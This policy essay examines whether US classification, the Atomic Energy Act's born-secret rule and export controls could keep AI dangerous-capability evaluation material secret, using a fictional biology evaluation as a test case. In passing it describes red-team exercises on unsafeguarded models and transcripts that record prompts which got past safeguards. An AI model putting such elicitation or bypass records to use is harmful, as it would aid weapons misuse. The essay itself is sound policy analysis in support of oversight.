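# Classification and export control as precedents for keeping AI evaluation material secret

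## What evaluation material is and which secrecy rules could govern it

States have long restricted technical information that could help an enemy build weapons. The United States does this mainly through classification, which limits who in the government and among its contractors may see a document, and through export control, which limits what anyone may pass to foreigners. Since about 2023, AI companies have been producing a new kind of sensitive technical information. They test whether their models can help with weapons development or cyberattacks, and an attacker could use the questions, answers and records from these tests. The secrecy rules predate such records, and lawyers, companies and officials are still working out which rules apply and which should.

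A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can give real help with serious harm. Companies run these tests partly because they have promised to. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organization that also tests models, covers twelve developers with published safety policies. Nine of them set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must add safeguards or hold a model back. California's Senate Bill 53 now also requires large developers to publish how they define and assess such thresholds.

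The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes three common methods of evaluating models in biology. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually graded automatically, that testers can reuse across models. In a red-team exercise, people play the attacker and interact with the model to try to get harmful help from it. A controlled study compares a group attempting a task with the model to a group using ordinary tools such as internet search. The difference in their performance is the model's "uplift."

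Large evaluations combine these methods. In 2026, Anthropic had specialists in chemical and biological defense develop attack scenarios with Claude Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 to 4. A 0 meant nothing beyond a textbook or a simple search, and a 4 meant insight that few experts could offer. The biologists' median rating was 2. Participants generally worked with an earlier version of the model that had no safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show whether a model knows the answer.

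### What the tests leave behind

Biosecurity specialists use the term "information hazard" for information that can do harm when shared, such as a working method. An "attention hazard" is a milder problem, in which a publication points people toward a dangerous possibility they might have overlooked, without teaching them a method. Evaluation material poses both hazards, to very different degrees.

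A question set is mostly an attention hazard. Its questions don't teach anyone how to make anything, but its choice of subjects shows what experts think is worth worrying about. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, one of the benchmarks in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), concentrates on pathogens that biosecurity experts picked for their potential use in weapons, so a list of its topics is in effect a small threat assessment. A leak also spoils the test, since developers may then train on the questions, deliberately or by accident, and later scores mean little. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) accordingly sorts biology tests into public ones, private ones on dual-use skills, and private high-risk ones that map directly onto harmful agents or deliberate stand-ins for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that researchers often test how much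 a model helps with a similar but harmless procedure, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, partly because they fear breaking national security laws or weapons treaties. This gives weaker evidence, because the tester then has to argue that skill at the harmless task carries over to the dangerous one.

Reference answers are more sensitive than questions, because an expert has checked that they are right. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, includes a mock-up with only two details of a sample question blacked out. About a thousand words are removed from the sample answer, nearly everything of substance. A detailed grading rubric is similarly sensitive, since it may list the steps that a correct answer must contain.

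Transcripts, the records of what testers typed and what the model replied, vary more. They can contain hazardous output that the released product would refuse to give, and the prompts that got past the safeguards. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) write in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that evaluators document how easily testers can get around a model's protections and what the model then reveals. Yet much of a raw transcript may be wrong. Anthropic's reviewers caught order-of-magnitude scaling errors and dose figures that turned out to be guesses, and they noticed that less expert users tended to carry such mistakes forward. A transcript with an expert's corrections is therefore probably more dangerous than the raw one.

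Elicitation notes describe how testers drew an ability out of the model: the prompts, the tools they gave it, any extra training, and the "scaffolding" (software that lets a model work through a task in steps). McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which single elicitation techniques raised benchmark performance enough to rival much larger models. Anyone with access to the model could repeat the methods in a good set of notes, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities as potentially sensitive to share. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the member firms keep details of such techniques within trusted networks but acknowledge that many experts would publish them. A possible compromise is to publish the hours spent and the general approach.

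Thresholds seem to be the least hazardous item, and many companies publish theirs in general terms. A precise threshold reveals slightly more, because a reader who also has a model's score can see how close the model came to the level its developer fears.

Scores are often harmless, but an attacker can use them to choose a model. The Forum therefore advises evaluators to name the models they tested without drawing attention to one that is both unusually helpful for causing harm and poorly safeguarded. A ranking is more useful to an attacker when the scores are further apart. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the top five models' pathogen-knowledge scores were within one percentage point of each other, which is too close to help anyone choose among them. A breakdown by topic would be more useful to an attacker than the total score, because it would show where a model is strong.

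The final report draws on all of this, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that most leading developers publish a version of it. The Forum's tiers are the industry's own attempt to divide the contents by who may see them. Outlines of methods, headline results, limitations and a redacted example question go to the public. Full threat models and detailed interpretation go to trusted researchers, agencies and other developers. Private question sets and specific exploitable weaknesses go only to those who need them in order to act, although the Forum would allow wider sharing of a weakness once the developer has fixed it or after a set time, such as 12 months.

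There are also arguments for publishing. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models can bring people with little bioscience training up to expert level or beyond on certain computer-based tasks. Its impact statement concedes that the finding is an attention hazard but defends publication, arguing that concealment would hide a fast-changing risk from the people who must respond to it. That argument is strong for a general finding, which defenders need and attackers could discover by trying the model, but much weaker for a reference answer. McCaslin and colleagues take a middle course. They would let a developer leave sensitive details out of its public report if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body publishes a statement about them.

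### The sample evaluation

The legal rules can be compared by applying each one to the same fictional case. A US company tests an unreleased model on biology, using 300 questions and 40 long tasks. The model scores 62% and human experts score 55%. Three of the 12 evaluators are foreign. One is British, one is Canadian, and one comes from a country outside the Australia Group, whose 43 members work together against the spread of chemical and biological weapons. The company has no government contract for the work. It holds every kind of evaluation material, from the questions to a draft report.

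The headline scores are less certain than they look. With 300 questions, a score of 62% has a margin of error of about five and a half points either way. The model's seven-point lead over the experts is only slightly larger than that, and the experts' own score is uncertain too. The comparison may also be uneven. In the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, for example, experts answered only subsets of questions matched to their own fields, while a score of 31% on the test is enough to beat their median. An outsider who sees only "62% against 55%" can't tell whether the company has found a dangerous model or written an odd test.

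Under the Forum's tiers, the company would normally publish both percentages and keep the 300 questions private. But if the model has crossed a threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may withhold most of the potentially harmful information and publish little beyond the overall level of risk. The public could therefore learn less about the riskiest models than about others. The guidelines are also voluntary, so a company can ignore them without breaking the law.

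### Four families of rules

Four bodies of US law and policy could turn such choices into duties.

| Rule | Who declares the control | What triggers it | Whom it binds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification under Executive Order 13526 | An official with written authority to classify | A listed subject, describable damage from disclosure, and a government tie to the information | Federal employees, contractors, licensees and grantees | On a set date or event, usually within 10 years and at most 25, with narrow exceptions |
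| Restricted Data (Atomic Energy Act) | Congress, through the statute's definition | The subject: nuclear weapons, special nuclear material and its use to produce energy | Everyone, on the government's reading | When the government removes the information from the category; there is no fixed date |
| Export control (EAR and ITAR) | The Commerce and State Departments write the rules; the holder must work out whether they apply | Release of controlled technical information to a foreign person, even inside the United States | Companies and individuals, with or without government ties | When the information becomes public in a way the rules recognize, or the agency lifts the control |
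| Controlled unclassified information (CUI) | An agency, relying on an existing law, regulation or government-wide policy | Government information, unclassified, that such a law or policy protects | Agencies, and outsiders through contracts or agreements | When the law or policy no longer requires protection, or the agency lifts the control |

Classification is the best known of the four. President Barack Obama signed Executive Order 13526 in December 2009, and the White House's *21st Century Government* reproduces the text. An official may classify information only if four conditions hold together:

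- The official has original classification authority, the written power to classify something for the first time.
- The US government owns the information, produces it or controls it, or someone produces it for the government.
- The information falls within a listed category. The list includes weapons of mass destruction and scientific matters relating to national security.
- The official determines that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

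Information is classified as Confidential if the expected damage is simply "damage," Secret if it is "serious damage," and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave damage." An official with significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified, and one in doubt about the level must choose the lower one. The order also forbids classifying information to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, and it exempts basic scientific research not clearly related to national security.

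Much of the sample evaluation would pass the subject and damage tests. An official could easily describe the harm from releasing a correct answer about a dangerous pathogen, though classifying the 62% score alone would be harder to justify. The material fails the government-tie test because the company made it with its own staff and money. Nobody at the company has authority to classify it, either. The order requires contractors, licensees and grantees who produce something they think needs classification to protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. That provision does not cover a company with no such relationship to the government, and neither does the order's list of people whom the government may sanction.

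Government involvement can make it unclear whether a test counts as produced for the government. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a chemistry test meant to help agencies judge the risk of AI models. Scale AI published it with the Commerce Department's AI-testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, spelled CAISSI in the article). The status of such a test would depend on the terms of the partnership. Agencies can classify tests they build themselves, and *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order published in the Federal Register, directs them to develop a classified benchmarking process for cyber capabilities.

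The other three families fill only part of the gap. Restricted Data can cover private work from the moment someone creates it, but only on nuclear subjects, and the sample evaluation is about biology. CUI again depends on a link to the government. Export control is the only family that plainly applies to the company as it stands, and it restricts release to foreigners. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that passing controlled biological information to a Canadian colleague in a Manhattan office counts as an export to Canada. The rules would not stop an American evaluator from showing the same information to an American neighbor.

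A clearance is a formal finding that the government may trust a person with classified information up to a certain level. The person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement before seeing any. Need-to-know is a separate finding that the person requires specific classified information to do a particular job. Under Executive Order 13526, the executive branch makes that finding, and the job must serve a lawful and authorized governmental function. A company's test of its own product ordinarily does not serve one.

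### Five questions for every mechanism

The same five questions apply to each mechanism in turn.

1. Does it reach private work? The company in the sample evaluation owns everything it has produced, so a rule for officials and contractors leaves it free to publish or sell the lot.
2. Is the boundary clear? Evaluators produce transcripts all day and need to know which ones fall under the rule before they send them to a colleague. An unclear rule invites some people to ignore it and others to lock up everything.
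3. Can qualified people still do the work? Many leading biosecurity experts are foreign nationals. Bloomfield and colleagues report that export authorization can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish an evaluation in weeks. If the company drops its three foreign evaluators to save time, it loses a quarter of the team.
4. Can people still find errors? Somebody outside the team has to be able to discover that an answer key is wrong, or that the experts who scored 55% had the wrong expertise.
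5. Does the control end? Evaluation material ages unevenly. The notes on how to get past one model's safeguards may be worthless once the company withdraws that model, while a correct answer about a pathogen stays correct for as long as the biology does, so a single expiry date for the whole file would be too late for some of it and too early for the rest.

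## Nuclear information that is secret from the moment it is created

Restricted Data is the one kind of classified information that, on the government's reading, can come into being in a private office without any official knowing about it. Congress created the category in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept it when it rewrote the law in 1954. The definition, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* repeats, takes in all data concerning any of three subjects:

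- the design, manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium)
- the use of special nuclear material in the production of energy

The only exception is for data that the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category.

The born-secret reading comes from the words "all data." The definition applies regardless of who produced the data, who paid for the work or whether anyone marked it secret, so a private physicist's sketch of a bomb falls under it as soon as she draws it. Under the U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*, the government must determine from time to time which data people could publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security," and must then declassify it. Until then, the data stays in the category. Under ordinary classification, by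 contrast, information is open until an authorized official classifies it.

The bill that Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945 was fairly liberal toward researchers, and its section on information was titled "Dissemination of Information." While Congress was debating it in early 1946, news broke that Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet, had defected in Canada and that 22 people had been arrested there. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, told a closed hearing that a British physicist had passed information to Soviet agents. Members of Congress toughened the section and renamed it "Control of Information." Almost everyone who knew how to build a bomb had learned it on a government project, so a rule that treated private and government work alike did little harm at the time. The 1954 Act let private companies into nuclear energy but kept the words "all data."

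### How the Energy Department applies the definition

The Energy Department now exercises the old Atomic Energy Commission's classification powers through a regulation, 10 CFR Part 1045. The department presumes that new information that fits the definition is Restricted Data until the director of its Office of Classification makes an "initial determination," which has five steps.

1. The information must fit the definition, and its unauthorized release must be reasonably likely to cause undue risk to the common defense and security.
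2. The director may not classify it for a forbidden purpose, such as hiding lawbreaking or error, avoiding embarrassment, restraining competition or holding back information that bears only on public health or the environment.
3. The director consults a list of presumptions. Detailed designs of nuclear explosives are presumptively Restricted Data. Basic science is presumptively unclassified, and the list names biology and medicine as examples. These are starting points, and the director can depart from them.
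4. The director weighs seven criteria. One is whether the information is so widely known, or so obvious to knowledgeable observers, that classifying it would make people doubt the whole system. Four concern harm: to US weapons, through help to hostile states, through help to terrorists, and to foreign relations. The remaining two favor release, and cover benefits to public debate, education and the economy, and savings or better public acceptance for government programs.
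5. If significant doubt remains, the director may not classify.

The regulation is therefore milder than the statute's wording, because its first step adds a harm test that the phrase "all data" lacks. But the information is presumed secret while the director decides, so any delay burdens whoever holds it.

A different official decides whether to declassify information, using the same seven criteria. Anyone may propose declassification in writing, and the department reviews its classification guides at least every five years. Restricted Data has no expiry date. An unauthorized disclosure doesn't declassify it, but the department must consider declassifying it if the leak is sufficiently credible.

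Section 1045.90 adds a safeguard for private work. The department can classify information that someone generated privately, outside any government contract, only through a written decision by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy, and neither may delegate the decision. The department must then announce in the Federal Register that it has made a determination, but it need not reveal any details. Older writing on the subject cites this provision as section 1045.21, its number before the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) rewrote the regulation.

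The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule issued in May, would have made Part 1045, including this provision, expire on July 13, 2031 unless the department extended it. The department withdrew the rule on July 9 after adverse comments, but a companion proposal could still have the same effect, according to *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner. Expiry would leave private researchers worse off because it would remove the requirement for a Secretary's signature but not the criminal penalties, which are set by statute.

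It is unclear how section 1045.90 fits with the born-secret doctrine. The Secretary's signature may only confirm that private work was Restricted Data from the start, or it may make the work Restricted Data, in which case private work isn't born secret. The phrase "may classify" favors the second reading, but Part 1045 applies to anyone who generates potential Restricted Data and requires anyone who plans to publish such material to get a government review first. A company could reasonably argue that it was free to speak until the Secretary signed, and a prosecutor could answer that the statute has no such condition. The courts have not settled the question, though they came closest in a case about a magazine article.

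### The Progressive case

In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, commissioned the freelance writer Howard Morland to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Morland had a degree in economics and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. Over six months he visited weapons facilities and interviewed employees, with the Energy Department's permission and usually after explaining who he was and what he wanted. He had no clearance and never had access to classified weapons documents, though it's possible that someone let a secret slip. He worked out an account of how a hydrogen bomb operates from what he learned.

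On February 27, 1979, the magazine sent the article to the Energy Department and asked it to verify the technical details. The department's director of classification and an assistant secretary decided that a significant portion was Restricted Data. Under today's section 1045.90, neither would rank high enough to make that decision about private work. The two officials offered to help rewrite the sensitive passages, but the magazine declined. On March 8 the government sued for a prior restraint, a court order forbidding publication in advance.

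The government conceded that some of the material was public but argued that the article set out concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another." Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics, swore that the public literature did not reveal the design described in the article. Theodore Postol, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory, swore for the defense that any competent physicist could derive the design from an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller.

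In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren sided with the government. He accepted that only a country with a large industry and many skilled scientists could build a hydrogen bomb, but he thought the article could help a medium-sized nation avoid failed approaches and build one sooner. He recalled that in the late 1930s French physicists had left a seemingly elementary point out of their equation for a chain reaction, and that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

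Warren knew how strongly American law disfavors prior restraint. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court had suggested that a government might stop a newspaper from printing troop movements in wartime. In 1971 it had refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished the Pentagon Papers case because the papers were historical, the government had shown little harm beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute applied. He compared bomb design to troop movements. He also relied on what he called the "disparity of risk," reasoning that a wrong ruling against the magazine would damage free speech but could be corrected by a later court, while a wrong ruling against the government might contribute to a nuclear war.

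The procedure gave the defendants little chance to test the evidence. Warren ruled on the basis of written statements, without cross-examination, and rejected a proposal to appoint independent experts. Morland and the editors refused clearances because they would have had to sign secrecy agreements. Their lawyers accepted clearances and so could not tell their clients what they had learned. The defense had no expert with direct knowledge of weapon design until Ray Kidder, a designer at the Livermore weapons laboratory, came forward to dispute the government's claims. The government, though a party to the lawsuit, also set the scope of the injunction. According to *U.S. v. The Progressive*, an encyclopedia account, the injunction covered whatever information in the article the Secretary of Energy had designated as Restricted Data.

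The defense then found that detailed reports on hydrogen bomb design had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government replied that it had declassified them by mistake, and Warren refused a request to lift the injunction. His opinion on the request was classified, and the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* records that the defendants could not get permission to read it.

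Meanwhile, the lawsuit was spreading the information it was meant to contain. A group of Argonne scientists complained to Senator John Glenn that the government's sworn statements had confirmed that Morland's design was substantially correct, which outsiders could not otherwise have known. The department classified their letter, but seven newspapers published it anyway. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons as a hobby, described his own design in a letter to another senator. A Wisconsin newspaper printed it on September 16, 1979, and the government gave up the case. On October 1, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeals in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) without an opinion on the merits. Morland's article appeared in November, and the Justice Department later announced that it would not prosecute.

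The case is a weak precedent. Warren was a trial judge deciding whether to block publication until a full trial, which never took place, and no higher court reviewed his reasoning. He also wrote that the likely harm would have justified an injunction even without the Atomic Energy Act, so his ruling did not depend on the born-secret doctrine. He held that publication met the Pentagon Papers standard of grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm, but the evidence was that some unnamed country might build a bomb earlier than it otherwise would, after years of industrial effort. A higher court could well have found that harm grave but not immediate.

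### Could a model's answers be Restricted Data?

In *AI "Born Secret"?*, Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson argue that the Atomic Energy Act may already apply to AI. They compare a language model to Morland because it also pieces together information from public sources, only faster. They reason that if a model's output explains how to build a nuclear weapon, that output may be Restricted Data even though every source was public, and the developer may be liable for communicating it.

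Zhang and Henderson then distinguish between releasing a closed model and releasing an open-weight one. The developer of a closed model can filter its outputs, so perhaps only the outputs are secret. With an open-weight model, anyone can remove the filters. If users can retrieve nuclear secrets from the weights, Zhang and Henderson suggest, the weights, or the part of them that holds the information, may have been secret since training put the information there. They also warn that the federal statute may displace state laws on the same subject. They want the government to publish thresholds and explain how developers should test for the problem.

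Zhang and Henderson's second precedent is John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who in 1976 designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information. They state that the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. Other popular accounts repeat this, but Zhang and Henderson cite no order, date or responsible official, so the claim is best treated as unconfirmed. It is also ambiguous, because on the born-secret reading the paper was Restricted Data as soon as Phillips wrote it, and nobody needed to classify it. An official who told him not to circulate it would have been giving a legal opinion rather than making a formal decision. Phillips wanted to show that the design was the easy part and that the government should guard plutonium better. His paper is good evidence that a capable outsider could make some progress on a bomb design using open sources, but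 poor evidence of how the government enforces the statute.

The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* makes it a crime to communicate, transmit or disclose the data, or to attempt or conspire to do so, with one of two states of mind. Possessing the data is not enough. If the person intends to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage, the maximum sentence is life in prison. If the person only has "reason to believe" that someone will use the data for either purpose, the maximum is ten years.

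An AI company would rarely have the intent, so a case against one would depend almost entirely on "reason to believe." Zhang and Henderson read Warren as having taken this for granted once he found the article harmful, and they suggest that a developer's public warnings about nuclear risk could be used as proof against it. Their reading has some support, since Warren gave little separate analysis of what the editors believed. But Energy Department officials had told the editors, by telephone and in person, exactly what they thought was wrong with the article and why. A developer that has received no such warning about a particular output is in a much stronger position, because general statements that future models might pose nuclear risks fall far short of showing that it knew the output was correct and secret.

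A company that evaluates its model on nuclear questions acquires "reasons to believe," so applying the provision strictly would penalize it for being more careful than a company that never checks.

The offense in the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data* may matter more to AI companies than the one Zhang and Henderson discuss. It has no injury element. A person commits it by knowingly passing Restricted Data to someone not authorized to receive it, while knowing or having reason to believe that it is Restricted Data. The offense applies only to people with a government connection, but these include present and former contractors of any federal agency, and their employees. On its face, it does not require the contract to involve nuclear work, so an AI company that sells a chatbot subscription to a federal agency might be covered.

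When a model answers a question, the party that could be said to "communicate" is the company that runs the service, because the offense applies to persons, which includes corporations but not software. Warren held that publishing in a magazine counts as communicating, and sending an answer to a paying customer is at least as close to the ordinary meaning of the word. But a magazine editor has read the article, while a company serving millions of users has not read the answers and may never learn that one of them contained a correct design detail. A company that uploads open weights acts more deliberately, but it transmits a large file of numbers without knowing which secrets, if any, a user could get out of it.

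The statute can cover a model's weights even if they are not "data", because it also applies to any document, instrument, "model" or information "involving or incorporating" Restricted Data. In 1954 "model" presumably meant a physical one. Part 1045 is similarly broad about electronic files. If the training material included a passage of Restricted Data and the model can reproduce it, the weights plausibly incorporate it, much as a compressed file would.

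The harder case is a model that never saw the secret but can work it out. Warren mentioned the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the yield of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. The photograph made the calculation possible, but it would be strange to say that the magazine contained the yield. A model that derives a design by reasoning is closer to Taylor than to the photograph, and nobody has suggested that a physicist's brain is Restricted Data because of what she could deduce. For such a model, only the outputs seem to fit the definition. The suggestion that only part of the weights might be secret is also hard to apply, because a network's knowledge is usually spread across many parameters that also do other things.

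To block a release in advance, the government would also have to satisfy the First Amendment by persuading a court that the output contained vital concepts missing from the public record, as Warren found Morland's article did. That would be harder to show now than in 1979 because far more about nuclear weapons is public. Warren also saw no plausible reason why citizens needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. His reasoning would support withholding a model's actual answer, but not suppressing the fact that the model could produce one, which citizens would need to know to debate AI policy.

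Zhang and Henderson's case is therefore strongest on its narrowest claim, that a company takes a real legal risk if it knows its hosted model gives out a particular nuclear secret and carries on. Their claim about open weights is much more speculative, and they end by doubting whether restrictions on information are the right tool once models can reconstruct such secrets for anyone. Their call for official guidance is hard to fault, because a company with no cleared staff can't grade a test of its model's nuclear knowledge on its own. It does not know which answers are right, and officials who do know may not tell it. Anthropic has turned to the NNSA, which runs the US nuclear weapons program, to test the nuclear knowledge of its Claude models.

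### What a born-secret rule for biology or cyber would need

The idea of extending the nuclear model is almost as old as the Progressive case. In its brief to Warren, the Federation of American Scientists warned that recombinant DNA might someday reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish, while raising policy questions that the public badly needed to discuss. The federation recommended negotiation over litigation. Cryptography came closer to getting its own rule. In the late 1970s the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, considered seeking legislation to control outside research on encryption, but judged this politically unrealistic and settled for voluntary review, which lasted about a decade before the field outgrew it.

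A born-secret law has to define its subject clearly enough for people to recognize it. The nuclear definition is broad, but it is tied to a few unusual materials and to devices that only governments build. A similar definition for biology, such as "all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of biological weapons", would have no such limits, because how a pathogen spreads, survives and evades immunity matters as much to a vaccine developer as to a weapon designer. Cyber is worse in one respect, because whoever finds a software flaw has to tell the maker before anyone can fix it, and a born-secret rule would make them go through an official.

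Someone must also have the authority and knowledge to release information. The Energy Department can do this for nuclear weapons because it runs the laboratories that design them. No single agency has comparable authority or knowledge in biology, where most of the expertise is in universities, hospitals and companies. Review can also be slow. When another agency refers new nuclear information for an initial determination, the director of classification has up to 90 days to report the result, and everyone must protect the material as at least Secret in the meantime. AI companies often finish an entire evaluation in less than 90 days.

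The hardest requirement to meet is giving people notice of what is restricted. In the first years of the Atomic Energy Act, declassifications were rare, and scientists often could not tell what they were allowed to publish or even discuss. Critics urged the Commission to issue detailed lists of what was *not* restricted. Under a similar rule for AI evaluation material, a biologist or security researcher who had never held a clearance would face the same uncertainty, and the more precisely the government described the restricted facts, the more it would reveal.

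Nuclear practice contains a partial answer. Government notices published in 1967 and 1972 let researchers develop new methods of isotope separation, the process behind uranium enrichment, without classification until the work showed a reasonable potential to produce practical quantities of special nuclear material. Researchers therefore have a rough idea of when their work will become secret. An AI rule could copy this by tying secrecy to a capability threshold. A company that was testing its models would then at least know that it was approaching the threshold.

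### The sample evaluation under a born-secret rule

The sample evaluation contains no Restricted Data because its subject is biology. If a detailed question on bomb design were added, that question, its answer and any transcript in which the model answered it correctly would be Restricted Data.

If Congress passed a biological counterpart with the nuclear wording, it would apply first to the reference answers, since each would become secret when an expert wrote it down. Many would then have to be checked against the criterion about widely known information. The human experts scored 55%, so on average they answered about 165 of the 300 questions correctly, and facts that a typical specialist can supply from memory are poor candidates for secrecy. Answers to the questions that nearly all the experts missed are better candidates, but the company would have to sort through the results to find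 them before it knew which part of its own file was secret.

Evaluators cannot know what the model will write until it appears on the screen, and by then someone without a clearance may have read it. The nuclear establishment faced the same problem in the 1960s, when it ran the "Nth Country Experiment" to see whether physicists with no access to weapons secrets could design a bomb from open sources. The experiment was, in effect, a dangerous-capability evaluation of people instead of a model. Its organizers gave the two physicists clearances because anything they worked out would be secret from the moment they created it. Doing the same here would mean clearing all 12 evaluators, including the three foreigners, before the first prompt.

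The 62% score doesn't reveal how to make anything, and a sensible director would release it. But the company couldn't count on that, because a phrase like "all data concerning" is broad enough to include a measurement of how accurately a model answers questions on the subject. The weights of a model that answers about 186 of the 300 questions correctly must also contain, or let it work out, much of whatever is secret in the answer key. If the law treated that as incorporating the secrets, the company's main product would become classified because the company chose to run the test.

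A narrower law could use the procedure in section 1045.90 instead of the "all data" definition. A senior official would sign an order naming particular answers or transcripts, serve it on the company and publish a notice that the order existed. The company would know what it had to protect, the 62% would stay public, and the three foreign evaluators could keep working on everything the order did not name. This would be ordinary classification extended to private work rather than a born-secret rule. The order would also come late, because the official cannot sign one until someone reports the dangerous answer.

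## Export rules for technical information applied to AI evaluations

Unlike the born-secret rule, export law applies to a biology test. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) traces the two main sets of regulations to two statutes. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods and information with both civilian and military uses. Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons. Each department lists the items it regulates, Commerce in the Commerce Control List and State in the US Munitions List.

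### "Technology" and "technical data"

The EAR govern "technology," meaning information necessary for the development, production or use of an item. The strictness of control depends on the item. The forum post *Using Export Controls to Reduce Biorisk* identifies the most important list entries for biology as 1C351 and 1C353, which cover dangerous pathogens, toxins and genetic material, and 1E001, which covers the associated technology, such as proprietary instructions for producing Nipah virus or ricin. The regulations limit such technology entries to "required" technology, the part peculiarly responsible for an item's controlled characteristics. That definition suits a machine tool with a rated precision better than a virus. It presumably excludes general laboratory skills, but it gives an evaluator little help in classifying a step that is routine for one organism but decisive for another.

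The ITAR term is "technical data," which JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* paraphrases as whatever someone would need to know to design, make, operate, test, repair or modify a defense article. Biological agents count as defense articles only if someone has designed or modified them for military purposes. Commerce therefore regulates information about a natural pathogen, and State regulates information about a weaponized version. A conversation with a model can move from Commerce's jurisdiction to State's when the tester's questions turn from growing an organism to weaponizing it.

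Both definitions depend on content, so it makes no difference whether a person or a model wrote the text, as Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues. Both sets of rules exempt published information, but a company's confidential test results generally don't count as published. Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Regulatory Agencies*, a guide for the laboratory's staff, warns that signing a confidentiality agreement about research subjects the research to export control. Most sensible AI companies would have their evaluators sign such an agreement, and would probably give up a possible exemption by doing so.

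### Exports that never leave the building

Lawyers call a release to a foreign person inside the United States a "deemed export." A conversation, a demonstration or a glimpse of a screen can count as a release. Under the EAR, the release is an export to the person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency," as quoted in an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. The ITAR rule is broader because it counts every citizenship the person has ever held. If an evaluator gave up Iranian citizenship and became British, the Commerce Department would treat a release under the EAR as an export to Britain only, while the State Department would treat a release under ITAR as an export to both Britain and Iran.

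Permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum count as US persons, so someone born abroad is not necessarily a "foreign person". Up to 70% of technical staff at leading AI labs are foreign-born, according to an article in Lawfare, but many of them may hold green cards or US passports, which would make them US persons. The three foreign evaluators in the sample evaluation have neither a green card nor a US passport.

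The authorization that the company needs depends on who receives the information and which department controls it.

| Recipient | Pathogen information (EAR) | Information on weaponized agents (ITAR) |
|---|---|---|
| The nine American evaluators | None | None |
| The British and Canadian evaluators | Often none, because both countries belong to the Australia Group | State Department authorization |
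| The third foreign evaluator | Usually a BIS license | State Department authorization, which the department generally refuses for countries under a US arms embargo |
| A British government institute | Often none | State Department authorization |
| CAISI, the US government's own AI-testing unit | None | None |

The ITAR contain exemptions for close allies, including the one for Australia and the United Kingdom that the Department of State finalized in December 2025, but Bloomfield and colleagues point out that these leave out controlled information about biological agents. This exclusion is why the two regimes treat the British and Canadian evaluators so differently. The Australia Group treatment covers only certain biological technologies, so the company still has to check the list entry before it relies on an evaluator's citizenship.

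### The sample evaluation from first prompt to repaired safeguards

The evaluators begin by writing questions. If the Canadian evaluator drafts hers from what she already knows, she probably causes no export, because the information is moving from a foreigner to Americans. The risk comes from information she receives, such as a colleague's reference answer that she has agreed to check. An unpublished answer on how to produce a listed toxin is EAR technology, which she and the British evaluator can normally read but the third evaluator can't. None of the three can read an answer about a weaponized agent until the State Department approves.

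Running the model is harder to manage because, as under a born-secret rule, nobody can screen an answer before it appears. Suppose the third evaluator types an innocuous question and the unreleased model, which has no safeguards, gives a correct production method. The release happens as the evaluator reads it. Bloomfield and colleagues list a Canadian researcher designing prompts about ricin as an example of a possible export, presumably because of what the model would send back. Access to the model may itself need a license. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a June 2026 order that required one for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, thinks the order could extend to a developer's foreign employees.

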